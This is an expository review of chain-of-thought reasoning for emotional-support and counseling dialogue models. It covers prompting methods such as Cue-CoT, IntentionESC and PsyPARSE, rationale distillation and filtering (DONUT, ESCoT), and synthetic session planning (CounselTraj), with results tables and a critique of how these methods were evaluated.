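# Chain-of-Thought Reasoning as a Training Signal for Dialogue and Counseling Models

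## What is chain of thought, and how does a dialogue model use it?

Chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer or reply. The technique grew out of work on arithmetic and logic puzzles, where writing out the steps often lets a model solve problems that it gets wrong when it answers immediately. Developers now train many models to reason this way by default, and researchers have applied the method to conversation, including conversation with people in distress. The text of one chain of thought is called a reasoning trace, or trace, whether the model itself, another model or a person wrote it.

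### From a message to a reply

Given the text so far, a language model estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Tokens are words or parts of words. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes how the model generates text by repeating this step, with one token added to the end of the text each time. The initial text is called the prompt. In a chat application, the prompt usually contains the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, and the reply is the text the model adds.

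Every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. If the model writes reasoning first, its reply depends on that reasoning as well as on the user's message. The model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, can be the same whether or not it reasons first.

Suppose a client writes to a support chatbot: "I cancelled on my friends again last night. They were already at the restaurant." A model that replies directly might write, "I'm sorry to hear that. Next time you could suggest something smaller, like coffee with just one of them." That is friendly enough, but it gives advice before anyone knows why the client stayed at home. A model that reasons first might write this trace:

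- **Emotion:** probably ashamed; "again" suggests a pattern that bothers them.
- **Likely cause:** unclear. Could be worry about the evening, exhaustion or trouble with one of the friends.
- **What the client wants:** to tell someone about it. They have not asked for advice.
- **Strategy:** reflect the feeling, then ask what happened before they cancelled.

The model might then reply, "It sounds like you feel bad about letting them down, and like this isn't the first time. What was going on for you in the hours before you cancelled?"

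This invented example shows only the form. A model could produce the second reply without a trace, or write the trace and then give the advice anyway. The trace is plausible if a reader finds its four lines sensible. It is faithful if it correctly reports what led the model to its reply, and a plausible trace may not be faithful.

### The notation

Write x for the dialogue history, meaning everything the model has to go on when its turn comes, z for the trace and y for the reply. Then:

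p(z, y | x) = p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The probability that the model writes a particular trace and then a particular reply, given the dialogue history, equals the probability of the trace given the history, times the probability of the reply given the history and the trace. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the same split for questions and answers in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*. Each factor is itself a product of next-token probabilities.

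Many different traces could lead to the same reply, so the overall chance of a reply is a sum over all of them:

P(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the model reads the client's message in one of two ways. With probability 0.7 it writes a trace like the one above, and then gives advice 10% of the time. With probability 0.3 it writes a trace that treats the message as a scheduling problem, and then gives advice 80% of the time. The overall chance of advice is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 31%. A developer who wants less premature advice could improve how well the model reads the client or how closely its replies follow that reading, since either can fail without the other.

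Zhou and colleagues add that this sum is a different quantity from the probability the same model assigns to y when it writes no trace. A model can therefore be more likely to give advice when it replies directly and more likely to ask questions when it reasons first.

Some systems keep z as numerical vectors and never turn it into words. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) calls this latent reasoning, in contrast to explicit chain of thought. Only the explicit kind leaves a trace that a client or clinician could read.

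### A short history

Researchers had models write out intermediate steps before the method was called chain of thought. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) cites "scratchpads", intermediate computations that Nye and colleagues used mainly to help models reason about computer programs.

The term "chain of thought" and the standard method come from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They built on few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes a few solved examples before the new question. These examples usually contain only questions and answers, but Wei and colleagues added the working between them. In their best-known example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the sample answer works through 5 + 6 = 11 instead of giving only 11. Eight such examples more than doubled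 the success rate of the largest models on GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems.

They also tested two simpler explanations. The model might benefit just from producing more tokens, so they had it write a row of dots before its answer. The worked examples might only help it recall relevant knowledge, so they moved the reasoning to after the answer. Both variants did about as well as ordinary prompting. At least in these arithmetic tests, the reasoning helped only when it consisted of actual steps and came before the answer.

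The gains appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and sometimes did worse than with ordinary prompting. This limit applied to prompting in 2022 and did not last once developers began training models to reason. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) got useful reasoning traces from models of seven and eight billion parameters.

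Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then showed that the worked examples were not necessary. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write its reasoning, and then gave it the question and reasoning in a second prompt that asked for the answer. Accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier arithmetic set, though worked examples still did better on both. The method brought no real gain on two tests of commonsense reasoning, and accuracy on one of them, CommonsenseQA, fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. These question-answering tests on a 2022 model provide little direct evidence about conversation. But everyday knowledge about people and situations is closer than arithmetic to what a supporter needs, so the gains in mathematics may not carry over.

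All of this was done through prompting alone. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to write a long chain of thought before responding. Models trained this way are called reasoning models. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a math competition for strong American high-school students, while the company's earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI hid the raw chain of thought from users and showed them a model-written summary. The company has since deprecated o1.

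*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), published in January 2025, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a comparable model. The company began with a version called R1-Zero and gave it a simple template that put the reasoning between one pair of markers and then the answer between another. A program rewarded correct final answers and the correct format, without constraining what the reasoning contained. Accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and the traces grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens as the model began to check and revise its own steps. The traces were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for the released R1 the company added example traces in a more conversational style and further rounds of training.

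Neither company found that the improvement extended evenly to open-ended writing. OpenAI's human raters did not prefer the early o1-preview release to GPT-4o on some natural language tasks, and DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero was limited in writing and open-domain question answering. Bhaskar and colleagues later found that several models trained to reason on mathematics scored 10 to 25 points lower on average across chat and creative writing than the team's own chat-trained models of similar size.

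### Three uses of a trace

A developer can instruct a chatbot to write a trace before it replies, for example by noting the client's emotion, the likely cause, what the client wants and a strategy. This doesn't change the model's parameters, and the trace affects only the reply that follows it.

The trace can also serve as training material. In supervised fine-tuning, a model that has already learned general language is trained further to reproduce example texts token by token. Here, each example would be a conversation with the four lines and a good reply attached. When another model, usually a larger one, generates the texts, the procedure is called distillation. The model that generates them is the teacher, and the model being trained is the student.

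The developer can instead let the model write its own traces and score the results. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several outputs, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For the cancelled dinner, the model might write eight different traces, each with a reply, and a scoring program would rate the eight replies. Often only the reply is scored, but training also makes the trace that preceded a good reply more likely. Preference optimization, a related method, takes two replies to the same client and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

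Projects often combine these methods. Bhaskar and colleagues first fine-tuned most of their models on traces and responses from Google's Gemini, then applied reinforcement learning. They had no access to Gemini's own chain of thought, so they prompted Gemini to write a simulated one, which may not resemble how Gemini arrived at its responses.

Keeping these uses apart helps when reading results, because if prompting a model for a trace makes its replies worse, training it on traces will not necessarily do the same. A gain after fine-tuning may also come from better example replies and have little to do with the reasoning attached to them.

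### Why conversation is harder to reason about than mathematics

A conversation rarely has one right reply, whereas a math problem usually has one right answer. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019) gives the example of someone who mentions a break-in. "When was the break-in?" and "Was anything stolen?" are both fine responses, but a metric that counts overlapping words would mark down the second if the first were the reference. A sentence can also have several good translations, but *Multi-Referenced Training for Dialogue Response Generation* (2020) notes that these largely overlap in words and meaning, while replies in a dialogue can differ in both. The client who cancelled could reasonably get a question, a reflection or a few words of reassurance.

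For mathematics, a program can compare the model's answer with the correct one and return 1 or 0. Chat replies have no answer key, so developers typically use a reward model, a second model that has learned from human preferences to score each reply. DeepSeek-AI warned that such scores are easier to exploit, since a model in training may find replies that score well without being good. For this reason, DeepSeek-AI used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of its final training stage.

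The other person's state is also hidden. A word problem normally contains what the solver needs, but the client's message does not show whether they were anxious, exhausted or avoiding someone. Much of a trace for dialogue consists of guesses about such things, and even careful deduction from x cannot settle them. Unlike someone solving a word problem, a supporter can ask, so the best conclusion for a trace is sometimes that there is not yet enough information.

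### Emotional support and counseling

*Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) defined emotional support conversation as a research task. A help-seeker arrives with a negative emotion, an intensity from 1 to 5 and an underlying problem, none of which the supporter knows in advance. The supporter tries to lower the intensity over several turns. Liu and colleagues meant the kind of help that friends, family or peers give, as distinct from professional counseling.

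Their framework has three stages: exploration of the problem, comforting, and action. The order is flexible. They argue that advice without exploration can be offensive or even harmful, and their example of irrelevant advice is to go for a walk to relax. The direct reply to the client above carries the same risk. Within the stages the supporter draws on support strategies, the kinds of move a reply can make. There are eight labels:

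- question
- restatement or paraphrasing
- reflection of feelings
- self-disclosure
- affirmation and reassurance
- providing suggestions
- information
- others

To collect examples, they trained crowdworkers as supporters, and only 425 of 5,449 applicants passed. The resulting dataset, ESConv, has 1,300 conversations. Supporters had to pick a strategy before writing each message, so every supporter turn comes with something like a one-line human trace. Turns often need more than one line, though. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) reports that 17.7% of ESConv's 15,325 supporter utterances combined two or more strategies, like the reply that reflects the client's feeling and then asks a question.

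ESConv has limits as a model of good support. One criterion for a high-quality conversation was that the help-seeker's own intensity rating fell by at least a point, so the dataset leans by design towards conversations that went well. The review *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026) calls it highly aligned with psychological counseling. That seems fair for its overall structure, which Liu and colleagues took from Hill's Helping Skills Theory, but they deliberately left out parts of the theory. They replaced its "insight" stage, which involves reinterpreting a person's behavior and feelings, with comforting because they considered insight too difficult and risky for inexperienced supporters. They dropped the skill of challenging irrational beliefs for similar reasons.

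Counseling proper includes those riskier moves, and a trained professional takes responsibility for them. It is also much harder to study with real data. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* that authentic transcripts are sensitive, privacy-restricted and costly to prepare, so researchers increasingly generate conversations with language models. Many also use one language model as a simulated client, which plays the person seeking help, and another as a model judge, which scores replies or whole sessions against a rubric. Gong and colleagues compared ten human, partly human and synthetic datasets and found that synthetic clients often end up about as relieved as real ones, but that synthetic conversations poorly reproduce how client and counselor respond to each other from one turn to the next.

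## What happens when a model is prompted to reason before it replies?

Prompting a model to write out its reasoning is the easiest way to use chain of thought, because it needs no training data. It is also easy to test by comparing the same model's outputs on the same input with and without the request. By 2024 researchers had published more than a thousand such comparisons, mostly on tasks other than conversation.

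### Where a generic instruction helps

For *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) screened 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that tested a chain-of-thought prompt against a prompt for a direct answer. Those papers contained 1,218 comparisons. Reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8, although reasoning used more computation.

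The paper's own experiments, with 14 models on 20 datasets, showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. The experiments also separated planning a solution from carrying it out, and chain of thought helped mainly with carrying it out. A supportive reply involves little of that second step, because no long calculation remains once a supporter has decided to reflect the client's shame and ask a question.

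One of the datasets, BiGGen Bench, is closer to conversation because it requires free-form answers. Sprague and colleagues had each model plan its answer first, then passed only the answer to a model judge. Planning slightly raised the share of answers that scored at least 4 out of 5.

These results date from just before reasoning models became common. Training has since raised mathematics scores much further, but Bhaskar and colleagues found that mathematics-trained models did poorly at chat, which suggests that the gap between the two kinds of task has not closed. It has also become harder to compare a model's replies with and without reasoning, because a reasoning model may write a trace whether or not the prompt asks for one.

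### Telling the model what to reason about

The prompt "Let's think step by step" leaves the choice of steps to the model. A math problem largely determines the steps, but Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain-of-Conceptual-Thought Elicits Daily Conversation in Large Language Models* that conversation has no clearly defined steps. Dialogue researchers have therefore written the steps into the prompt, though they disagree about what those steps should be.

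In *Cue-CoT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the model reads the conversation for cues to the user's personality, emotion and psychological state, and writes down what it infers before it replies.

*IntentionESC* (Zhang, Wang and Jin, 2025) adds the supporter's purpose to the reasoning chain. The model first considers the main issue and its causes, the person's emotions, what they need, and how their relationship with the supporter is developing. It then states an intention, such as clarifying a vague account or instilling hope, guided by a set of twelve adapted from a list for therapists. Each intention maps to certain support strategies, and the model picks a strategy before it writes the reply. In the paper's example, someone has lost a job. A supporter who wants them to feel understood will offer comfort, while one who wants to solve the problem quickly will tell them to start applying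 elsewhere.

In Chain-of-Conceptual-Thought, the method of Gu and colleagues, the model writes only a short label before each sentence of its reply, usually chosen from a supplied list of emotions, strategies or topics. The emotion labels describe the tone of the reply, so the prompt never requires the model to say how the client feels. Short pieces of the trace z alternate with sentences of the reply y, whereas the other methods complete z before starting y.

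The most elaborate of the four comes from Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PsyPARSE*. Their system interviews the client to build a profile, then searches a database of counseling reports for therapies that suited similar cases. It tries out the best candidates in simulated dialogues and keeps the therapy that scores highest. Before each turn it drafts four replies, and a simulated client reacts to every one. The system sends the draft with the highest score:

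score(R, P) = w₁ · E(R) + w₂ · S(R, P)

Here R is a draft reply, P is the predicted reaction, E measures the draft's empathy, and S measures how stable the conversation would remain. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each measure counts.

The table below applies a generic prompt and the four staged methods to the client who cancelled on friends already at the restaurant. The traces are invented.

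| Prompt | What the model must write | Possible trace |
|---|---|---|
| "Think step by step" | Nothing specific | Late cancellations annoy friends. Smaller plans are easier to keep. Suggest coffee with one person. |
| *Cue-CoT* | Personality, emotion, psychological state | Conscientious; ashamed; possibly anxious in company. |
| *IntentionESC* | Issue and cause, emotion, need, relationship, intention, strategy | Repeated cancelling, cause unknown; ashamed; wants to be heard; early in the conversation. Clarify, using an open question. |
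| Chain-of-Conceptual-Thought | A label before each sentence | Reflection of feelings, then question. |
| *PsyPARSE* | Draft replies and the client's likely reaction to each | Advice: client says "yeah, maybe" and withdraws. Question: client describes the hour before dinner. |

Every step in the generic trace makes sense, but the client's feelings never come up because the prompt didn't instruct the model to consider them. The staged prompts make that omission less likely, but they can also push the model to guess. Two sentences about a missed dinner reveal almost nothing about someone's personality, yet a model given a slot for personality may fill it anyway. When Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to label conversations, they allowed for this by instructing it to write "None" for anything it could not infer.

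### Do staged prompts improve the replies?

*Cue-CoT* has the broadest test of the four, with about 7,300 Chinese and English dialogues that range from general questions to posts about mental health. Five models, including ChatGPT and several with six or seven billion parameters, each replied with and without the inference step. ChatGPT then judged which reply was more helpful and which was more acceptable.

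The researchers tried the method in two forms. One uses a single prompt to ask for both the inferences and the reply. The other asks for the inferences in one call to the model, then supplies them with the conversation in a second call that asks for the reply. Both follow the same split, p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), where x is the conversation, z the inferences and y the reply, but their results differed widely. On a set of English questions, the small model Alpaca won 19.5% of helpfulness comparisons when given the single prompt and 80.8% when given separate calls. On Chinese mental-health questions, ChatGLM's win rate rose from 33.0% to 83.6%.

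The small models mostly failed to follow the longer instruction. ChatGLM continued the dialogue instead of following it, while Alpaca often wrote the user's status but no reply. This was a weakness of small models in 2023 and does not show that reasoning in a single call is generally worse. ChatGPT followed the single prompt better, and with separate calls it won 83% to 96% of helpfulness comparisons, depending on the dataset.

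The win rates may be partly due to position, because the staged reply always came second in the main evaluation. With that order, the ChatGPT judge agreed with three master's students on 66% to 88% of the English pairs. With the order reversed, agreement fell to between 28% and 60%. The students, who compared 100 pairs of ChatGPT replies from each dataset, also favored the staged versions, so the direction of the result probably holds.

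Gu and colleagues relied more on human raters. Four annotators rated replies that Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and GPT-4o wrote for emotional support conversations. They also rated replies written with other prompts that ask the model for extra work, including self-refine, in which the model criticizes and rewrites its own draft, and an "emotional chain of thought", in which it makes a series of decisions about emotion before replying.

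| Satisfaction rating | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reply | 2.60 | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| Self-refine | 2.80 | 3.05 | 3.60 |
| Emotional chain of thought | 2.83 | 3.03 | 3.53 |
| Chain-of-Conceptual-Thought | 3.08 | 3.41 | 3.82 |

A label before each sentence therefore helped more than a longer analysis. The strategy labels seem to matter most. Removing them lowered the 8B model's rating from 3.08 to 2.80, while removing the emotion labels lowered it only to 3.00. This fits the idea that the models gained more from having to choose a support strategy than from having to name a feeling.

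In the same experiments, a model judge and human raters favored different replies. GPT-4o preferred the labeled 8B replies to the dataset's human-written ones 72% of the time, but human annotators gave the dataset's replies a higher satisfaction rating (3.30 versus 3.08).

*PsyPARSE* reports the largest gains, but language models played every role in its test. The 50 clients were language models built from counseling reports, and another language model scored the dialogues out of 100. With DeepSeek-V3 as the counselor, the paper's method raised the score for fitting the reply to the client's circumstances from 80.5 to 95.7, and the score for human-like quality from 85.6 to 94.9. A generic chain-of-thought prompt reached 85.7 and 91.0, a larger benefit than Sprague and colleagues' results would suggest.

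The simulated dialogues and reactions seem to contribute to human-like quality, which dropped to 84.8 without them, slightly below the plain model. The retrieved therapies seem to contribute to the fit to the client's circumstances, which dropped to 83.0 without them. It is hard to know whether the simulations would help with real people, because the system used one simulated client to prepare its replies and was then tested on another. If the two behave alike, the system's predictions will look better than they would in a clinic.

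Certified counselors also rated the dialogues from 0 to 3, and *PsyPARSE* scored highest there too. The generic chain-of-thought prompt scored exactly 0.15 higher than the plain model on each of empathy, choice of therapy, consistency and strategy. For each of the three other comparison prompts, the change was also the same across all four ratings. Separate ratings of four qualities rarely change by identical amounts, so I would put little weight on them without the underlying scores.

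### When the chain is longer than the model can use

In *IntentionESC*, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on conversations that GPT-4 had annotated with a reasoning chain, and compared this model with other trained systems. Although the chain reads like a prompt, the study does not show what prompting alone achieves. Its results still bear on how many steps to ask for, because the researchers also trained versions that skipped some steps. Professional annotators ranked the outputs from 1 (best) to 5 for empathy and informativeness.

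On single replies, the full chain did worse than going straight to a strategy and reply. Its average rank was 3.29 against 2.72 for empathy and 3.30 against 3.09 for informativeness, where lower is better. The model inferred intentions well but had trouble choosing a strategy and writing a reply to match. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the long chain had left it with too little training on these final steps, so they added training examples that contained only the strategy and reply. The ranks then improved to 2.60 for empathy and 2.37 for informativeness.

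The version that stated an intention without first analyzing the situation ranked worst overall in whole conversations, at 3.48 against 3.12 for the direct version. Presumably, a supporter needs to understand the client to choose a good intention. The samples were small, though, with 30 single replies and 20 conversations with a GPT-4 client, and the annotators agreed only weakly about the conversations.

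### Borrowing a counselor's reasoning

In all these methods, a model determines the content of the trace. In *Can Large Language Models be Used to Provide Psychological Counselling?*, Inaba, Ukiyo and Takamizo (2024) put human reasoning into the prompt instead. Counselors played both client and counselor in six Japanese text conversations, on subjects such as a controlling partner, a fight with a friend and the meaning of life. For three of the conversations, the person who had played the counselor annotated the counselor's messages with their key points and intentions. For the other three, a counselor who had not taken part did this.

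At each point where the counselor had replied, GPT-4 received the conversation so far, with the intentions behind the counselor's messages noted in brackets before them. For example, the intention noted for one opening line was to reassure the client that they could talk freely. The prompt also contained six guidelines, including to show empathy and to check how the client feels about an opinion. GPT-4 then wrote its own intention, followed by a reply.

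Other professional counselors rated the replies from 0 (bad) to 2 (good). The human counselors' replies averaged 0.99 and GPT-4's averaged 0.94, a difference that was not significant. In direct comparisons, the counselor's reply scored higher in 34.8% of cases and GPT-4's in 30.5%. GPT-4 received more of both the highest and the lowest ratings. The human average includes many brief messages such as "I see", which tended to get a 1. Agreement between raters was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

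The annotations gave GPT-4 the reason for each earlier move, which a transcript lacks. Inaba and colleagues did not test GPT-4 without these notes, so it is unknown how much they improved its replies. The guidelines and the transcript alone could account for the scores. GPT-4 also had the advantage of conversations that a professional had steered up to that point, and it never had to continue from its own previous reply. An automated service would have no counselor to write the notes.

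### What the extra reasoning costs

Reasoning before replying adds latency because the client waits while the model writes the trace, and separate calls add further delay. *Cue-CoT* tested an additional step in which ChatGPT planned its reply after inferring the user's state. Acceptability improved on five of six datasets and declined on the one with the longest dialogues. *PsyPARSE* needs at least eight generations per turn, four drafts and four reactions, before it can reply. The drafts can run in parallel, but each reaction has to wait for its draft. With ten drafts, the score for human-like quality rose only from 94.9 to 96.4. Putting labels before sentences adds far less delay, since it takes only a few extra words in a single call.

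Gu and colleagues found that their labels raised the average message length from 46 to 67 on a benchmark of everyday conversation. In the Japanese study, GPT-4 averaged about 54 words per turn and the counselors about 39, although GPT-4's count may include its bracketed intentions. Longer replies can be better, but they also leave more room for lecturing. In one case, GPT-4 stated that it meant to empathize with a student who felt lonely at school. It agreed that being alone was lonely, then told the student that it was important to create a comfortable environment. In another reply, it told a client that their kindness had caused them to suffer, and a counselor warned that this could teach the client not to be kind. The study didn't test GPT-4 without the stated intentions, so it can't show whether reasoning made GPT-4 more likely to lecture.

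Errors in a model's reasoning can carry over into its reply. If a model gets each of three inferences right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, all three will be right only about 73% of the time. If the model wrongly infers social anxiety from the cancelled dinner, its reply may offer breathing exercises to someone who was exhausted after a double shift. No one has measured how often this happens with these prompts. *Cue-CoT* did not test the accuracy of the inferences because several readings of a user can each support a good reply, and a wrong reading can also lead to one.

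Separate calls at least let a developer filter out a doubtful inference in the reasoning trace or replace it with something the client has said. This protects the reply only if the reply follows the trace. When Zhang and colleagues checked 100 outputs from their trained model, the match between strategy and reply scored lower than the earlier steps. In one conversation, the model chose "providing suggestions" as its strategy for a lonely client but then asked what the client liked to do when lonely.

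## Where do reasoning traces for dialogue and counseling come from?

A transcript of a counseling session supplies the dialogue history x and the counselor's reply y, but no trace z of what the counselor was thinking. Training a model to reason before it replies requires all three.

Counselors could write the traces themselves, but Inaba and colleagues obtained such notes for only six conversations. ESConv has only a strategy label for each supporter message.

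Developers could also copy the traces that a reasoning model writes before its replies. Companies often hide these traces, so developers ask the teacher model to write a simulated trace instead, as Bhaskar and colleagues did with Gemini.

Many projects have a language model, the teacher, write reasoning traces for existing conversations. The teacher is usually given the reply it has to explain, so it samples a trace z from p(z | x, y), where x is the conversation history and y is the reply. The student, the model trained on these traces, has a harder task because it must reason before the reply exists, so it has to learn p(z | x).

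### Writing many rationales and discarding the bad ones

Chae, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Dialogue Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Commonsense-aware Conversational Agents*, built a dataset of rationales for everyday conversation. They found that language models relied too much on obvious cues, such as repeated words, and that the models' rationales often contradicted the dialogue or did not help predict the reply. The researchers therefore gave the rationales a fixed form and filtered them.

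For each message after the first, ChatGPT received the conversation so far and the real next reply, then wrote three questions and answers about what the speakers had left unsaid, such as their feelings or intentions. In one example, Yovani has rescued a coffee mug that Viggo left on the counter, and Viggo thanks him. The questions ask what Yovani did, how Viggo reacted and what Yovani might want to convey next. The last answer is that Yovani understands how important coffee is to Viggo. The real reply was "Any time. I know how much you love your coffee in the morning." Nothing earlier in the dialogue mentions how Viggo feels about coffee, so ChatGPT probably took this answer from the reply.

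ChatGPT wrote ten rationales for each message, and two filters removed the weaker ones. The first filter checked whether a rationale fit the conversation. To build it, the researchers had ChatGPT write some rationales from only the last message of the history, then trained a smaller model to tell these apart from sound rationales based on the whole conversation. The filter discarded any rationale that resembled those written without the full context.

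The second filter checks whether the rationale helps to predict the real reply. It keeps a rationale z if:

p(y | x, z) / p(y | x) > 0.95

The probabilities come from Cosmo, a dialogue model with three billion parameters, and p(y | x) is the probability it assigns to the real reply without a rationale. Suppose that probability is 0.0020. A rationale that raises it to 0.0030 has a ratio of 1.5 and passes the filter. A rationale that lowers it slightly, to 0.00194, has a ratio of 0.97 and also passes. The filter therefore removes rationales that make the real reply clearly less likely, but keeps some that don't help.

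The two filters together removed 122,319 candidates, about a quarter of the total. The remaining 367,000 rationales, attached to 10,000 dialogues, form a dataset called DONUT, which cost about $1,200 to annotate. Human judges compared rationales that passed a filter with ones that failed it. They found the passing rationale more consistent in 71% of cases for the first filter and more helpful in 74% for the second.

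Chae and colleagues then fine-tuned DOCTOR, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, to write such rationales from the conversation alone. A separate dialogue model uses the rationale and the conversation to write the reply. When that model was ChatGPT, judges found replies written with DOCTOR's rationales more natural than replies written without them in 67% of comparisons and more specific in 58%. The differences in consistency and engagement were not significant.

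DOCTOR's rationales also led to more natural replies than ChatGPT's own rationales did, again in 67% of comparisons. DOCTOR was a small student model with ChatGPT as its teacher, but it had learned from filtered rationales written with the real reply in view. ChatGPT had neither the filtering nor the real reply when it wrote rationales for its own replies.

Filtering the rationales seems to improve the model's replies. The researchers trained one model on rationales that had passed the first filter and another on rationales that had failed it, and judges found the first model's replies more natural in 70% of comparisons. This probably overstates the benefit, since a developer who skipped the filter would train on mostly acceptable rationales.

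### Rationales that describe things that never happened

A teacher model can also invent parts of the conversation. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) documented this in *Continual Dialogue State Tracking via Reason-of-Select Distillation*, which studies a simpler task than counseling. A booking system, for example, must track details such as the date of an appointment, even when the user mentions several dates and changes their mind. They gave a teacher model the dialogue and the correct value, and asked it to explain why that value was correct rather than the alternatives.

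In one rationale, the teacher model, LLaMA-2-70B, justified its choice of appointment date with details that were not in the dialogue. The teacher had the correct value from the start, so it could reach the right conclusion through false reasoning, and checking only the conclusion would miss the error.

To reduce the problem, Feng and colleagues had the teacher write five candidate rationales. They also had it write six bad rationales by giving it wrong values to justify. An embedding model, which turns texts into vectors that are closer together when the texts are more similar in meaning, then picked the candidate that was close to the dialogue and far from the bad rationales. An automatic metric scored how likely the rationales were to be invented, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score fell from 19.3 to 14.2 for ChatGPT's rationales and from 21.7 to 15.9 for LLaMA-2-70B's.

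The selection also improved the student model. The seven-billion-parameter model got every detail right 63.0% of the time without rationales, 67.0% after training on randomly chosen candidates, and 70.2% after training on the selected ones. Even the lowest-ranked candidates raised accuracy from 63.0% to 65.7%, so a relatively poor explanation can still be useful for training.

Reasoning traces are harder to check in counseling. A reader can look up whether a user mentioned the 8th of March, but a claim that a client feels ashamed may be wrong even if nothing in the transcript contradicts it.

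### Drafting with a model and correcting by hand

Human review is a better check on such claims than a similarity score, but it is expensive. For *ESCoT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT draft the reasoning and people correct it.

The conversations were synthetic too. ChatGPT wrote them from short descriptions of a person's problem, using ESConv's support strategies and six more, such as setting homework or asking the person to imagine a different outcome. Fifteen people with a background in counseling generally ranked these conversations above ESConv's human ones. They may still be unrealistic, since the synthetic datasets Gong and colleagues examined poorly reproduced how client and counselor respond to each other.

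For 1,708 of the conversations, ChatGPT then explained the supporter's latest message in four parts. Applied to the client who cancelled on friends, the result might look like this:

- **Emotion:** The client feels ashamed.
- **Stimulus:** They cancelled when their friends were already at the restaurant.
- **Appraisal:** The client thinks they keep letting people down.
- **Strategy reason:** To help the client feel understood, the supporter can use "reflection of feelings" to name the shame.

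The prompt named the strategy, so ChatGPT only had to justify that choice. The human correctors fixed vague emotions, missing details, long-winded appraisals and strategies that did not match the reply.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the corrected chains and on versions with some parts removed. Three annotators rated 50 replies from each resulting model on a scale from 0 to 2. A separate check measured how often the reply carried out the strategy named in the chain.

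| Written before the reply | Coherence | Informativeness | Empathy | Reply matches strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.63 | 1.32 | 1.42 | n/a |
| Strategy reason | 1.44 | 1.19 | 1.40 | 64% |
| Emotion, strategy reason | 1.63 | 1.36 | 1.66 | 79% |
| All four parts | 1.65 | 1.51 | 1.71 | 85% |

The full chain made replies more empathetic and informative but barely changed their coherence. A strategy reason alone was worse than no chain. *IntentionESC* reported a similar result for intentions stated without an analysis of the situation. Agreement between annotators was only fair, so the smaller differences in the table may not be real.

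All versions used corrected chains, so the experiment cannot show how much the corrections contributed. But correcting the chains limited the size of the dataset, which is more than 200 times smaller than DONUT if each chain counts as one rationale.

### Planning a session before writing it

The traces described so far each explain a single reply. A counselor also has some idea of where the session is going, and may hold back a suggestion until the client has said more. *CounselTraj* (Qi and Inaba, November 2026) uses this session-level planning to produce better training conversations.

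Synthetic counseling data has several weaknesses. The sessions are short, and the clients explain nearly everything at the start. The counselors tend to express empathy and then ask a question, over and over. In one Chinese dataset, 67.4% of counselor messages end with a question mark. The clients also rarely give responses like "mm-hm", which made up 8.8% of client messages in a sample of human role-play sessions. A labeling model found only one such response among about 26,500 client messages sampled from four synthetic datasets.

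The method has four steps:

1. A model labels every message in 1,006 highly rated Japanese role-play sessions, in which trained counselors played both parts. The labels describe what a message does, such as asking an open question, reflecting a feeling, hesitating or resisting.
2. A model condenses each session into a short Chinese dialogue that resembles existing synthetic data.
3. A planning model learns to predict the full session's sequence of labels from the short dialogue.
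4. The planner produces a sequence for a new synthetic dialogue, and another model expands the dialogue into a full session, using the sequence as a loose guide.

Two model judges used a 0-to-5 scale to score sessions expanded from 600 short dialogues. The original dialogues averaged 2.36. Asking a model to lengthen them without a plan barely raised the average, to 2.43, while using the planner's sequences raised it to 4.24. Sequences the planner had made for a different dialogue still raised it to 3.41. More than half of the gain from planning therefore came from following the general course of a human session, whether or not the plan suited the client.

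Three psychology undergraduates preferred the expanded sessions to the originals in 71% to 76% of comparisons. Against counseling dialogues from professional books, the expanded sessions won only 28% of comparisons and lost 46%.

Qi and Inaba used the method to create 10,964 sessions and fine-tuned a model, CounselTrajLM, on them. It learns to predict the counselor's next reply from the conversation so far, but not to write the plan. The planning only improves the example replies, so a client or clinician using CounselTrajLM would have no trace to read.

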